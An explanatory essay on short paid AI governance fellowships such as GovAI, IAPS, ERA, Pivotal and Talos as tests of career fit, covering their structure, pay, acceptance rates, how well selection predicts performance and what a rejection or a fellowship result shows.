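# Short research fellowships as fit tests for AI governance careers

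## What the fellowships are and why people are advised to try them

AI governance is work on the laws, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. It covers questions such as which tests a developer should run before releasing a model, and how governments should control access to advanced chips. In 2023, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do a lot of good, divided the field into six kinds of work: government, policy research, jobs inside AI companies, advocacy and lobbying, outside auditing of AI systems, and international coordination.

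Someone outside the field has little way of knowing whether AI governance work would suit them. A common suggestion is to spend about three months on a fellowship, a short, paid programme in which a newcomer (the fellow) carries out a project under an experienced person (the mentor) and then moves on. The fellowship is meant as a fit test, which is a limited trial of a kind of work to learn whether one is good at it and wants to continue. It tests both because a person may write good policy papers but dislike the work, or enjoy it but write poor ones.

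A fellowship also builds career capital, the skills, connections, credentials and savings that make later jobs easier to get and do well. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*, research experience is both the most important qualification for research jobs and the way people find out whether research suits them. Even a fellow who decides against the field leaves with a piece of work and some contacts.

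### The programmes

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at Yale University in 2016 and is now an independent think tank. It runs fellowships in two cities, described in GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* and *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, has all its fellows spend the first two weeks in Washington, after which they can work there, in London or from home, according to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. ERA hosts its fellows in Cambridge, England, and Pivotal hosts its fellows in a shared AI safety office in London. Talos prepares about 50 people a year for policy careers in Europe.

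| Programme | Length | Place | Pay | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, London | 12 weeks | In person | £12,000 on the research track | Research project; a separate track for applied projects |
| GovAI, Washington | 12 weeks | In person | $21,000 | Research project on US AI policy |
| IAPS | 12 weeks | Washington, London or remote | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows; $3,000 more in Washington or London | Research or applied policy work |
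| ERA | 10 weeks | Cambridge | £10,000 | Research on governance, technical governance or technical safety |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks | London | £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows; £2,000 towards housing for those from elsewhere | Research project |
| Talos | 9 weeks of training, then a possible placement of 4–6 months | Online, then Brussels; most placements also in Brussels | Paid placement | Reading and a policy brief, then work at a host organisation |
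| CHERI | Now Pivotal | Switzerland, before the move to London | – | Student research on global catastrophic risks |

Only GovAI and IAPS run for three months. ERA now lasts ten weeks, but in early 2026 it lasted eight, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Fellowship (Winter 2026)* entry. (The board advertises jobs and programmes to followers of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.) Talos instead starts with eight weeks of weekly online readings and talks, followed by a week of workshops and meetings in Brussels. Fellows try the daily work only if they go on to a placement, which the board describes as an opportunity at organisations such as The Future Society, a think tank. Someone who completes only the training has tested their interest in the subject more than their ability to do the job.

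Many fellows also stay longer than the advertised lengths, so for a good share of participants the trial lasts closer to half a year. More than half of the last IAPS cohort extended their fellowships by 4 to 12 weeks. Pivotal offers up to six further months for strong projects and reports that about 90% of extension requests in its last cohort were approved. ERA has funded positions of six months or more for its top fellows.

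GovAI has expanded quickly. In the opening note to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), director Ben Garfinkel counts a record 74 participants in 2025, when GovAI ran two cohorts in London and its first in Washington. The section on talent programmes gives the number as 81 and the increase as 125%, which implies 36 fellows in 2024. The higher figure fits the rest of the report better, because GovAI describes its plan for about 100 fellows in 2026 as growth of nearly 25%. IAPS expects to take up to 45 people in spring 2027, and Pivotal's cohorts have about 25.

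The work fellows do during the programme limits what they can learn from it. Research-track fellows do a research project, which samples only one of the six kinds of work that 80,000 Hours listed. GovAI and IAPS have therefore added applied tracks for other work, such as communications, operations or policy engagement. GovAI takes its applied projects from its own staff and from partners that have included the UK's AI Security Institute and the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy. Applied fellows at IAPS have run policy workshops and helped to assess grant applications. However, GovAI steers people who want to explain research to policymakers towards its research track, because its researchers do their own policy engagement.

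MATS, a mainly technical AI safety fellowship, is the nearest substitute where the governance programmes have published no data of their own.

### What became of CHERI

Older lists of fellowships often include CHERI, the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative. It started as a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland, according to the EA Forum's *Pivotal Research (prev. CHERI)* entry, and ran a summer research fellowship for students. Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended two grants totaling $286,500 to the fellowship.

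In 2024 CHERI changed its name to Pivotal Research, and its fellowship became the Pivotal Research Fellowship. Pivotal numbered that summer's programme as its fourth, so it counts the CHERI years as its own history. It dropped the Swiss name because its projects now extended beyond Switzerland. The fellowship moved to London, mainly because few people in Switzerland worked on global catastrophic risks, but the rest of the organisation did not move. Asked about the move, Pivotal also said, from its experience outside the established centres, that a seasonal fellowship is a poor way to build a new local community because the fellows leave when it ends.

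CHERI is easy to confuse with CERI, a Cambridge organisation that later became ERA. ERA cited this confusion as a reason for changing its name, and counted five groups with nearly identical acronyms.

### Who recommends a fellowship as a test

The idea of using a fellowship as a trial comes mostly from advisers. In its 2023 article, 80,000 Hours listed fellowships as one way for readers to test their fit, along with internships, entry-level jobs, temporary placements and independent research, and said that all of these would also count as career capital. For research, the article suggested writing responses to existing work on AI policy and sending them to people in the field for comment. It advised limiting this to "maybe a month or a bit longer", unless the writer had funding or very encouraging feedback.

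In its current review, 80,000 Hours still recommends a month of writing and is clearer about what should follow. Getting good feedback and enjoying the process is an excellent sign. If someone has neither praise nor a sense of progress after a month or so, 80,000 Hours advises against much more solitary work, but it does not advise giving up on research. Many researchers need mentors and colleagues, especially early on, and may do better in a fellowship or a graduate programme. Unlike the 2023 article, the review adds that people who find they can be productive only in a close-knit team should probably avoid most research careers, because most research is fairly independent.

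So the fellowship, once one option among several, has become a second trial of research for people whose first trial was inconclusive. This is a sensible way to give another chance to people whom the first trial wrongly discouraged. But GovAI looks for clear writing and strong reasoning when it selects fellows, and Pivotal accepts only about 3% of applicants. The people this advice sends towards fellowships may be among the less likely to get one, because a month of unremarkable posts is weak support for an application.

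The same review also recommends fellowships as one of the best ways to enter policy work. It mostly lists routes into the US government, such as the Presidential Innovation Fellowship, TechCongress and the Horizon Fellowship, and many fellowships of this type require an advanced degree. The review includes GovAI and IAPS among its top organisations but leaves their fellowships off this list. A reader who is outside the United States, or who just wants three months of policy research, would have to learn about the programmes in the table from another source.

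GovAI describes its fellowship as a way to "accelerate or launch" a career, rather than as a test of fit. Its selection criteria include a serious interest in using that career to help society through the transition to advanced AI, which does not quite describe an undecided applicant. IAPS comes closer by inviting people who are "considering a career in policy", but it too calls its fellowship a talent development programme. A third party, the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, explicitly lists the IAPS research track under "Testing your fit for a certain career path", and it gave ERA's winter 2026 programme the same tag.

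A programme that exists to launch careers will put its effort into helping people succeed and stay in the field. It has less reason to help them reach a well-founded conclusion that the work doesn't suit them, so fellows who want help with that question will have to ask for it. The advisers also have ties to the field. 80,000 Hours discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also supported the CHERI fellowship.

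### Cheaper tests

A twelve-week fellowship at 40 hours a week takes 480 hours. That is a moderate amount of time for a test of fit, since the options range from an afternoon's conversation to several years in a job. Several other tests take far less time.

Conversations are the quickest way to test fit. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* says that 20 to 30 informal chats are not unusual for someone who wants to break into a new part of Washington or work out which role might suit them. At half an hour each, that is 10 to 15 hours, plus the time to arrange them. For advice on how to approach people, 80,000 Hours refers readers to Emerging Tech Policy, a free careers site run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which also runs the Horizon Fellowship. Conversations are good for ruling out jobs whose daily routine sounds unbearable, but they give almost no evidence about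 ability.

A course takes somewhat more time. The Frontier AI Governance course from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, takes six days full time, or can be spread out around a job. GovAI runs a free evening programme for US policy professionals that takes five hours a week for twelve weeks. These courses will show whether a person stays interested in the subject once the reading becomes technical, but they don't require spending weeks on a question nobody has answered yet, which is much of a research job.

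Writing is the test of fit closest to the work itself. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, argues that researching and writing posts on topics of one's own choice is roughly the best part of an entry-level think tank job, and that students who don't enjoy it are probably a poor fit for policy research. Disliking the best part of a job is a bad sign, but enjoying it is only weak evidence that someone would enjoy the rest, such as working on a question someone else has chosen or rewriting a draft for the third time. ChinaTalk's rule is about enjoyment, whereas the caution from 80,000 Hours is about progress. A person who likes the writing but makes no progress alone has passed the first test and has no clear result on the second, and a mentor could tell them most in this situation.

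A fellowship is paid, unlike a blog, so someone without savings may find it easier to afford even though it takes longer. But most of the programmes require a move to another city for two or three months. GovAI's Washington fellowship and the Washington track at IAPS are also open only to people who already have the right to work in the United States, while GovAI in London can sponsor a temporary visa and ERA covers visa costs. An employee would have to take leave or resign, although GovAI in Washington and IAPS make a few part-time arrangements. The programmes also have to provide a salary, a desk and a senior person's attention, none of which a blog requires.

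Applications for GovAI's summer 2027 fellowships close on 22 November 2026, and the fellowships start on 7 June 2027. In between, an applicant could do the recommended month of writing, get comments on it and repeat the exercise several times. Even those who win a place would lose little by doing this, since they would arrive knowing whether they can work alone and could use the three months to find out what changes with a mentor.

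## How applicants are chosen and what the result tells them

The fellowship programmes reject almost all applicants, so for most people who take the advice to try a fellowship, the application is the only test they get. What they learn from it depends largely on how far they progress.

GovAI chooses its London research fellows in three rounds. In the first, everyone submits a written application, and GovAI asks some applicants to take an automated abstract reasoning test of about 20 minutes. Those who advance do a paid, remote work test, which is a sample task resembling the job. The last round is a remote interview and reference checks.

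GovAI looks for clear writing, strong reasoning, relevant expertise, good judgment about which research directions are worth pursuing, and openness to feedback. An application form can show expertise and some writing ability, but it gives little idea of how someone would choose between research directions. The work test is the stage most like a fellow's job, but most applicants never reach it. An applicant rejected in the first round learns mainly how their form compared with others.

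The other programmes use similar steps but look for somewhat different people. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, ERA values "reasoning transparency and epistemic humility above all else", which means it wants applicants to show how they reached a view and admit what they don't know. IAPS looks first for good judgment and an aptitude for understanding the implications of AI, and treats research and writing skills as a plus. At Pivotal, a strong match with a specific mentor can often matter more than an applicant's overall background.

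| Programme | First step | Later steps | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, London research track | Written application, then a 20-minute reasoning test for some | Paid work test; interview and references | About 0.45% in 2025, London and Washington together |
| IAPS | Written application | Written task and short recorded interview; live interview | About 0.5% in 2025 |
| ERA | Essay questions, about 2 hours | Interview for the top 20% or so; second interview and references | About 1%, by one applicant's account |
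| Pivotal | Form of under an hour, plus 15–30 minutes for each mentor | Short video interview; work task for a specific mentor; personal interview | About 3% |

### Acceptance rates

GovAI received 18,000 applications for its 81 places in 2025, so it accepted fewer than one applicant in 200. Garfinkel's older estimate of about 5% for the summer fellowship is long out of date. The acceptance rate rose slightly from 2024, when GovAI had 9,700 applications and about 36 fellows, or 0.37%. IAPS's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) reports 29 fellows from over 5,600 applicants.

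ERA's acceptance rate is less certain. An applicant who blogs as yeedrag believed that about 20% of applicants reached the second round, 3% reached the final round and 1% got an offer. The 20% figure agrees with ERA's *About the Fellowship*. ERA plans to take 30 to 35 fellows in winter 2027, so a 1% rate would imply at least 3,000 applications.

These percentages depend on who counts as an applicant. A comment made on behalf of MATS, *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, puts its summer 2025 acceptance rate at 4.3% of those who started the process but about 7% of those who completed every stage. GovAI and IAPS give only totals. If many of their applications were hasty or incomplete, a careful applicant's chances are better than the overall rate.

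### Whether applying is worth it

A calculator in Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* treats an application as a bet. It estimates the expected value, which is the average gain or loss if someone could make the same bet many times:

expected value = P × (F + I − A) + V − C

P is the chance of an offer. F is the financial value of the fellowship, which is the stipend plus about £1,500 in covered costs. I is the intangible value, such as mentorship, contacts and the good the fellow expects to do. A is the value of whatever the applicant would do instead. V is the value of what they learn by applying, and C is the value of the time they spend applying, usually two to four hours.

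Pivotal's first example is an undergraduate who thinks they have a 2% chance of being accepted. They value their time at £20 an hour, need four hours to apply, and would otherwise earn £3,000 from part-time work. They put the intangible value of the fellowship at £8,000. The calculation is 0.02 × (7,500 + 8,000 − 3,000) + 10 − 80 = £180, so they should apply.

The second example is a professional with a 10% chance of being accepted, who values their time at £60 an hour and needs three hours to apply. They would give up £16,000 from their current job and put the fellowship's intangible value at £10,000. The expected value of applying is 0.10 × (7,500 + 10,000 − 16,000) + 10 − 180 = −£20. Their chance is five times the undergraduate's, but the fellowship is worth only £1,500 more to them than their current job. A senior fellow's higher stipend would raise the expected value to £180. If they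 spent two hours on the application instead of three, even the ordinary place would be worth applying for, with an expected value of £40.

The professional's result depends on a guess about intangible benefits. Valuing them at £10,200 instead of £10,000 would make the professional break even, and nobody can estimate the worth of a professional network that precisely. The formula also treats an offer as binding, but applicants can decline, so someone with an excellent job risks only the hours they spend applying. Pivotal gives two rules for using the calculator, and both lead to more applications. It tells people to follow their gut if the result is against applying and this feels wrong, and to trust the numbers if the result favours applying and they feel unsure.

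A reader who was looking for work raised several objections in the comments, including that a job seeker who applies may be giving up another application with better odds rather than an evening off. Pivotal replied that most applicants don't spend all their time applying, and that the value they place on their time covers much of this. It thought the alternative to the fellowship itself mattered far more, because the fellowship takes over 100 times as many hours as the application. It agreed that applicants should also count the intangible value of the alternative.

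The commenter also expected a few exceptional people to be likely to get in and most others to have almost no chance. Pivotal didn't address this in its replies, although its post does suggest that applicants should compare themselves with past fellows. If the commenter is right, someone who uses the average acceptance rate in the calculation may have a much lower chance than that. At a 0.5% chance, the undergraduate's bet would lose £7.50 on average.

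Repeated rejection is also demoralising. Pivotal agreed, and suggested that people who hate applying value their time at a higher rate, perhaps £200 an hour. At that rate, the undergraduate's gain of £180 becomes a loss of £540. Pivotal guessed that acceptance rates for AI safety fellowships had stayed about the same for two years because the number of places had grown along with interest. Its own fellowship grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

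Both worked cases value what the applicant learns at £10. The commenter presumed that most applicants get no feedback and argued that interviews teach more, which is a reason to prefer programmes where one is likely to get an interview. Pivotal called its £10 conservative and thought the difference would usually be too small to matter, but said the information could be worth considerably more to people trying several similar fellowships. For anyone who uses the application as a fit test, the value of this information is the most important term in the formula. About 97 in 100 applicants to Pivotal get only the information in return for applying.

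### How well selection predicts performance

A rejection is evidence of poor fit only if the programmes can tell from an application who would do well. Psychologists who study hiring measure this by correlating candidates' scores with their later performance. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-examined the combined results of earlier studies and concluded that the usual selection methods remain useful but predict performance considerably less well than researchers had thought.

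The ranking of methods may change too. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, an article from SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, reports that structured interviews may be the best predictor, ahead of cognitive ability. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same planned questions. Other psychologists dispute the lower estimates for cognitive tests. If Sackett and colleagues are right, it is unfortunate that GovAI uses a reasoning test early and interviews only the last few candidates, though interviewing 18,000 people would be impractical.

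The dispute is partly about a problem called range restriction. Employers see only the performance of the people they hire, and those people tend to have similar scores. Suppose a test score has a correlation of 0.4 with performance among all applicants, and a programme admits the top 10% by score. Among those admitted, the correlation will be only about 0.18, because they all have high scores. Researchers often adjust their results upwards to allow for this, and Sackett and colleagues found that earlier work had systematically adjusted too far.

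The most detailed evidence on fellowships comes from MATS (2026), an unsigned set of 31 analyses from May, meant to inform selection for the autumn cohort. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 programme. A language model screened the applicants and graded their materials. Mentors' teams then reviewed and ranked those who remained, and about 120 people got offers.

MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) compares applications from three earlier cohorts with the ratings mentors later gave the fellows. The inputs included education, a coding score and, for the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence. Together they explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in ratings (100% would be perfect prediction). The write-up's summary figure of under 25% is wrong for two of the three cohorts.

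Even so, the higher figures probably overstate how much an application reveals. The calculation included only 55 to 67 fellows per cohort, and with so few people, any set of inputs will seem to explain something by chance. In the first cohort, five meaningless inputs would explain about 9% on average, while the real ones explained 8%. In the other two cohorts, nine meaningless inputs would explain about 14% and 17% on average.

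In MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026), a randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher coding-test score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70 to 78% of the time. Among fellows, however, the scores had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings (−0.11, −0.18 and 0.02). The analysis presents this as strong evidence against using the test to score applicants.

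That conclusion goes too far, because mentors rated only people whom MATS had admitted. Range restriction would weaken the correlation even if the test worked well. Also, someone admitted despite a poor coding score probably had another strength, such as an impressive research record, and may have done well because of it. Fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for commitment to the mission, with correlations of −0.29 and −0.33 in two of the cohorts. One would expect this if MATS had accepted weaker coders for their motivation. With about 60 or 70 fellows in a cohort, each correlation is also uncertain by roughly ±0.25. The test may well distinguish competent programmers from the rest but be useless for ranking the competent ones.

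The ratings are an imperfect measure too. Mentors scored four qualities separately, but fellows who scored high on one usually scored high on the others. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor who is impressed by a fellow overall rates them higher on everything. A fellow's rating also depends on the project and on how well they get on with the mentor, neither of which an application can show.

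These results come mostly from technical applicants. A written work test is closer to policy research than a coding test is to most AI safety research, so GovAI may choose more accurately than MATS. GovAI has built a database of its alumni's careers and plans to use it to improve selection. But it leaves out rejected applicants, so it can't show how many of them would have done well.

### What a rejection means

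In 2023, 80,000 Hours advised people to apply for many openings and see how far they got. It said that if someone put a lot of effort into applying widely for AI governance research and got neither promising offers nor much encouragement, this "might be a significant signal" that they were unlikely to thrive in it.

A single rejection is much weaker evidence. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 30% of applicants are well suited to the work and each have a 10% chance of an offer, while the others each have a 1% chance. The overall acceptance rate would be 3.7%, close to Pivotal's. An applicant who starts out 30% confident that they are well suited should be 28% confident after one rejection and 14% confident after ten. A single offer at the start would have raised their confidence to 81%.

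So 80,000 Hours is right that a long run of rejections is informative. But the calculation assumes that the ten decisions are independent, and programmes that read much the same CV and essays will tend to make the same mistakes. The advice also dates from 2023, and GovAI's applications nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. When good applicants greatly outnumber places, most of them will get rejections too.

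One person's results can vary a lot between programmes. The technical applicant yeedrag got offers from ERA and from Astra, a paid fellowship in Berkeley. MATS rejected them after a perfect coding score and a work test. MARS, an unpaid and mostly online programme, also rejected them. SPAR, another unpaid online programme, rejected them from every project they had applied for, then let them in after two mentors who had interviewed them asked why yeedrag wasn't there. Someone with the same abilities who had applied only to MARS and MATS might have concluded that they should give up.

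Applicants can also fail for reasons that have little to do with research ability. Pivotal may have no mentor who suits them. MATS found signs that its process penalised text that a detector had flagged as AI-written, and recommended a more explicit policy on AI use.

Applicants can learn more from the stage at which they were rejected than from the rejection itself. An applicant who reaches ERA's first interview is in roughly the top fifth, even if later rejected. MATS considers fine ranking among its strongest candidates "largely guesswork", so someone rejected at the last step has little reason to doubt their ability. MATS is more confident about the weakest applications, which mentors' teams almost never ranked. But this shows only that two parts of the selection process agreed, not that those applicants would have done badly as fellows.

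Reapplying may help. Returning applicants do better in MATS's selection process than first-time applicants, mostly because more of them get through the early stages. They may have improved, or stronger applicants may be more likely to return, and MATS can't yet tell these explanations apart.

A rejection doesn't show whether a person would enjoy the work, which is half of what a fit test is for. Applicants who reach the work test get some idea, because they try a task like the job and can notice whether they want to do more of it. Those rejected at the form stage don't get that chance. They can learn more from the month of writing that 80,000 Hours recommends, especially if people in the field read and comment on the results. If someone has five form-stage rejections and several encouraging readers, the readers' opinions deserve more weight because the readers have seen the person's research.

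## What three months of mentored work can show

Fellows on GovAI's research track in London have two weeks to explore the field before they agree on a research proposal with their supervisor, who comes from GovAI's staff or wider network. A research manager helps them choose an audience and a format, such as a report, journal article, op-ed or blog post. They then have about ten weeks to do the research, collect comments and finish the piece.

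Fellows spend some of those ten weeks on other activities. They attend workshops and weekly seminars, question experts, and comment on each other's unfinished work. GovAI also encourages them to discuss future jobs with its staff and contacts. ERA offers a similar mix. Its eight-week 2025 programme hosted over 30 speakers and 15 workshops, or about one event per working day.

The programmes differ most in who chooses the research question. GovAI's fellows choose their own. IAPS usually has fellows join work their mentor has already started, because it thinks this gives them a fuller experience of policy work, and it accepts only a few independent proposals per cohort. In 2025 Pivotal began asking people to apply to particular mentors, so that projects would have a clear scope from the start. ERA selects its fellows first, then develops a project with each of them and finds them a mentor,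 but it doesn't promise a particular one. Someone who wants to know whether they can find a good research question will therefore learn more at GovAI or ERA. IAPS is a better test of working to somebody else's agenda, which junior staff usually have to do. It also gives fellows weekly coaching on careers, project management and productivity, besides their mentor meetings.

In *My reflections on doing a research fellowship*, a lawyer describes nine weeks at Pivotal in early 2025. The lawyer wanted to study the legal liability of AI developers, mainly in the UK, and needed three weeks to narrow this to a manageable topic, while also sending short outlines to outside experts for comment. The lawyer spent the next three weeks writing drafts, which other fellows criticised in group sessions, and the last three finishing the paper. The lawyer finished within the nine weeks, but most of the cohort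 completed their projects after the fellowship ended.

### Mentorship, a finished piece of work and contacts

A mentor is supposed to help a newcomer avoid mistakes that are easy to make alone, such as choosing a question that is far too big. At ERA, the mentor recommends reading, comments on the research, advises on where to publish and introduces the fellow to others in the field. A research manager keeps the project on course. In Washington, each of GovAI's research managers looks after about ten fellows.

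The lawyer at Pivotal called the weekly meetings with the mentor "absolutely central" to the experience. A former fellow quoted in ERA's *Alumni outcomes* credits the mentorship with helping them quickly get better at finding research questions that are important and feasible. But ERA chose its twelve testimonials from more than 200 fellows, and none of the twelve can know how they would have done without a mentor.

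Mentors also spend little time with their fellows. ERA's weekly calls last an hour, which adds up to ten hours over the programme, or 2.5% of a fellow's time at 40 hours a week. A mentor will therefore judge a fellow's ability mostly by their drafts and how they respond to comments. This is still much more evidence than anyone had during selection.

The finished piece is meant to give employers something to judge. Claire Dennis, an ERA fellow in 2023, co-wrote a report on what role the United Nations could play in governing AI models, and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. Tao Burga, an IAPS fellow in 2024, co-wrote a paper with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, on whether building governance mechanisms into AI chips would benefit American chip firms. Calvin Duff spent a GovAI winter fellowship studying how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on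 advanced AI. He then became a senior fellow at IAPS, according to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*.

These are good results, but programmes publicise their successes. IAPS's account of its 2024 cohort is more useful because it covers all twelve fellows. It names a publication for only two of them, Burga and Christopher Covino, who wrote an article on how AI companies could regulate themselves. Most of the others researched a topic, developed a framework or contributed to a host organisation's work. Some publications may have come later, but a fellow shouldn't count on having one after three months.

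Papers can also come from programmes other than research fellowships. In *My Experience as a Talos Fellow*, Mason-Williams (2025) describes doing the Talos training alongside a PhD. The programme inspired a paper on making AI research easier to reproduce, which a workshop at a major machine learning conference accepted. Mason-Williams already had a research background, so this is weak evidence of what Talos would do for someone who had never written a paper.

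Former fellows praise the contacts they made more warmly than any other benefit. The lawyer found that experts were far more willing to talk to "a Pivotal fellow", and advised future fellows to contact as many people as possible. In another of ERA's testimonials, from 2023, a former fellow wrote that they would very probably not be in their current job without the fellowship, and credited the network of mentor, research manager and other fellows. This claim is stronger than most because it is about what would have happened without the fellowship, but it is still one person's guess.

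Fellows' ratings are high too. Pivotal reports an average of 8.8 out of 10 for quality and 9.1 for whether fellows would recommend the programme to a peer. It adds that satisfaction scores "could be easily gamed" and don't measure research impact. They don't measure fit either, because a fellow who enjoyed the company but learned that they never want to write another policy paper could reasonably give the programme a 9.

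### Ability, enjoyment and demand

A fellowship can test whether a person is good at the work, whether they enjoy it, and whether anyone would hire them to do it. The three answers can easily differ.

The mentor is the best judge of ability, but most mentors will want to be encouraging. A fellow will probably learn more by asking "Would you hire me for a junior research job?" than by asking whether a draft is any good. How much the mentor helped also affects what a good paper shows. If the mentor supplied the question and most of the structure, it shows the fellow can do research under close guidance.

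Only the fellow can judge whether they enjoy the work, and enjoying the company of the other fellows makes this harder to tell. The lawyer thought meeting them was perhaps the best part of the programme, and IAPS reports that fellows in its Washington office also consider these relationships among the most valuable parts. Many research jobs don't come with a couple of dozen new friends at the same stage of life. The lawyer spent the last three weeks absorbed in redrafting, and the time passed quickly and without much stress. This is better evidence, and it suggests that the lawyer liked the work itself.

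Demand is the hardest of the three to judge from praise. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes how its Canadian author left software development, took a master's degree in international affairs and wrote a thesis on how states should prepare for AI crises. PhD students and government officials kept saying the author sounded extremely well qualified. The author then applied for every government job that seemed related to technology policy, and for openings at the organisations affiliated with a major international report on AI safety. None of these applications led to an interview.

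A fellowship might have helped the author, who had never done one. One application asked for the most impactful area of AI governance they had worked on, and they had no good answer. But the author found few suitable jobs in Canada, which a fellowship wouldn't have changed. People who aren't hiring, including many mentors, risk nothing by calling someone highly qualified.

A job offer from an organisation that has seen the fellow's work is much better evidence. Three of the twelve IAPS fellows in 2024 did their projects with The Future Society, which hired all three. Fellows with other hosts can test demand by applying for jobs during the programme. The lawyer put off applying to have a finished paper to show, and later regretted it.

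### How far a result should change someone's mind

Suppose 100 people start a fellowship and 40 of them are suited to the work. A fellow gets a good result if their mentor is impressed and they want to continue. If 80% of the suited fellows and 30% of the others get good results (all these numbers are invented), that makes 32 suited and 18 unsuited fellows with good results. A fellow with a good result then has a 64% chance of being suited to the work (32 of 50), compared with 16% for a fellow with a bad result (8 of 50).

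Programmes select their fellows, so the share who are suited may be higher than 40%. If it were 80%, a bad result would mean much less:

| Chance of fit at the start | After a good result | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 16% |
| 80% | 91% | 53% |

A fellow who had strong reasons to expect a good fit should still think a good fit slightly more likely than not after three disappointing months. They might try a different mentor or kind of project before giving up. A fellow who started out doubtful and had the same experience has good reason to consider a different career.

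Praise is less informative when mentors are polite. If mentors told 95% of suited fellows and 80% of the others that they had done well, this praise would raise a fellow's chance of being suited from 40% to only 44%. Criticism would be rare and worth taking seriously, since it would lower the chance from 40% to 14%.

A poor match with a mentor makes a bad result less informative. The lawyer's three or four preferred mentors were unavailable, and a suitable one turned up only near the start of the fellowship. The mentor makes the final decision on the match at IAPS, and the research manager does at ERA. Suppose a poor match cuts the share of suited fellows who get a good result from 80% to 60%, and leaves the share of unsuited fellows who do at 30%. A fellow who began with an 80% chance of being suited would still have a 70% chance after a bad result.

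The topic also affects how much a result shows. Duff had trained in written Chinese for the British Foreign Office, and the lawyer wrote about liability. Both could draw on years of earlier work, so a good result showed less about how they would handle an unfamiliar subject. A fellow who picks an unfamiliar topic in the first two weeks may do badly on it but might have thrived on another.

Fellows may also be short of time. *Fellowship experience* (2025) describes its author's first weeks in a technical fellowship. The author was replying to reviewers of an earlier paper while trying to think of ideas and not seem uninformed, had two other projects besides the fellowship one, and hardly slept. A mentor who formed an opinion in those weeks would have learned little about how this person works when rested.

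An extension gives both sides more time to judge fit, but Pivotal and ERA offer extensions mainly to fellows who are already doing well. Fellows with unclear results may be the least likely to get extra months, even though they would learn the most from them.

### Work other than research

A more basic objection to the research fellowship as a fit test is that much of AI governance consists of persuading people, organising projects or getting decisions through a government department. Someone who writes mediocre reports could be excellent at getting six agencies to agree on a rule, and a research project would mislead them about their future in the field.

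Selection makes this problem worse. A programme that takes only the top 5% of researchers will reject someone at the 94th percentile, even if that person would be at the 99th percentile in advocacy. Research fellowships are also the most visible way into the field, so rejected applicants may conclude that it has no place for them. Employers recognise the names of these fellowships and may favour former fellows even for management jobs, so many non-research posts go to people who were first selected for their research.

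It can make sense to hire this way, because a researcher can learn to manage people gradually, on the job, whereas a manager who doesn't understand the subject will struggle to tell which projects matter. But this is a reason to hire people who know the subject, and plenty of people know a subject well without having any talent for writing papers about it.

Kairos and Constellation, two AI safety organisations, think the field is short of generalists, meaning people who can run programmes, operations and whole organisations. In 2026 they counted about 20 research fellowships, which together took 2,000 to 2,500 fellows a year, and only about seven fellowships for other work, which took around 300. They believe, from their own experience and that of their contacts, that research jobs attract dozens of qualified applicants while other jobs often attract five or fewer. Employers hesitate to trust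 beginners with important operational work, so beginners have nowhere to show that they can do it. Both organisations were launching a programme for generalists when they made this argument, and their figures cover technical safety as well as governance. But the imbalance they describe is large enough that a moderate error in the count wouldn't change the conclusion.

The objection applies less to some research fellowships than to others. A student quoted in Stanford FSI's *On Governing Frontier AI Models* spent a summer at an AI governance centre in Oxford and counted recruiting collaborators for a paper, which takes persuasion, among the main achievements. IAPS fellows have briefed government officials and organised an international conference for 200 people, according to Effective Altruism New Zealand's *AI Policy Fellowship*. Even fellows on research projects can ask to do some of this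 work.

The applied tracks at GovAI and IAPS address the objection more directly. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists past projects such as running an event series, managing policy engagement work, designing a training programme for policymakers and automating an organisation's internal processes. The organisation that proposed the project presumably needs it done, so it has a practical reason to notice whether the fellow does it well.

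But these tracks mostly suit people who already have the skill. GovAI looks for "signals of excellence" in the applicant's own area and expects the most promising candidates to have relevant professional experience. IAPS recommends its applied track to people from neighbouring fields such as government or event organising, and to researchers who want to change roles. Yvette Bourcicot, a senior fellow in 2026, had been a senior official responsible for US Army personnel policy before she worked with The Future Society on putting state AI safety laws into practice. Her fellowship could test whether she liked AI policy, but it could hardly test whether she could work with officials. A recent graduate unsure whether they would be good at operations will find it harder to get a place.

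The Generator Residency, which Kairos and Constellation launched, is more open to beginners. It brought 27 residents to Berkeley for three months in summer 2026, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. They ran workshops for professionals considering a move into AI safety, supported university groups and worked as chiefs of staff at new organisations. Residents pitch and carry out their own projects, which is a good test for a future founder or programme manager but would give them little evidence of whether they could tolerate working in a government ministry.

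Talos placements come closest to testing that. Fellows spend four to six months doing the ordinary work of a think tank, government body or international organisation. This is a longer and more realistic trial than a research project, although Talos offers it only to its top fellows. Talos covers the cost, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* confirms, so taking a fellow is weaker evidence of demand than hiring one afterwards would be.

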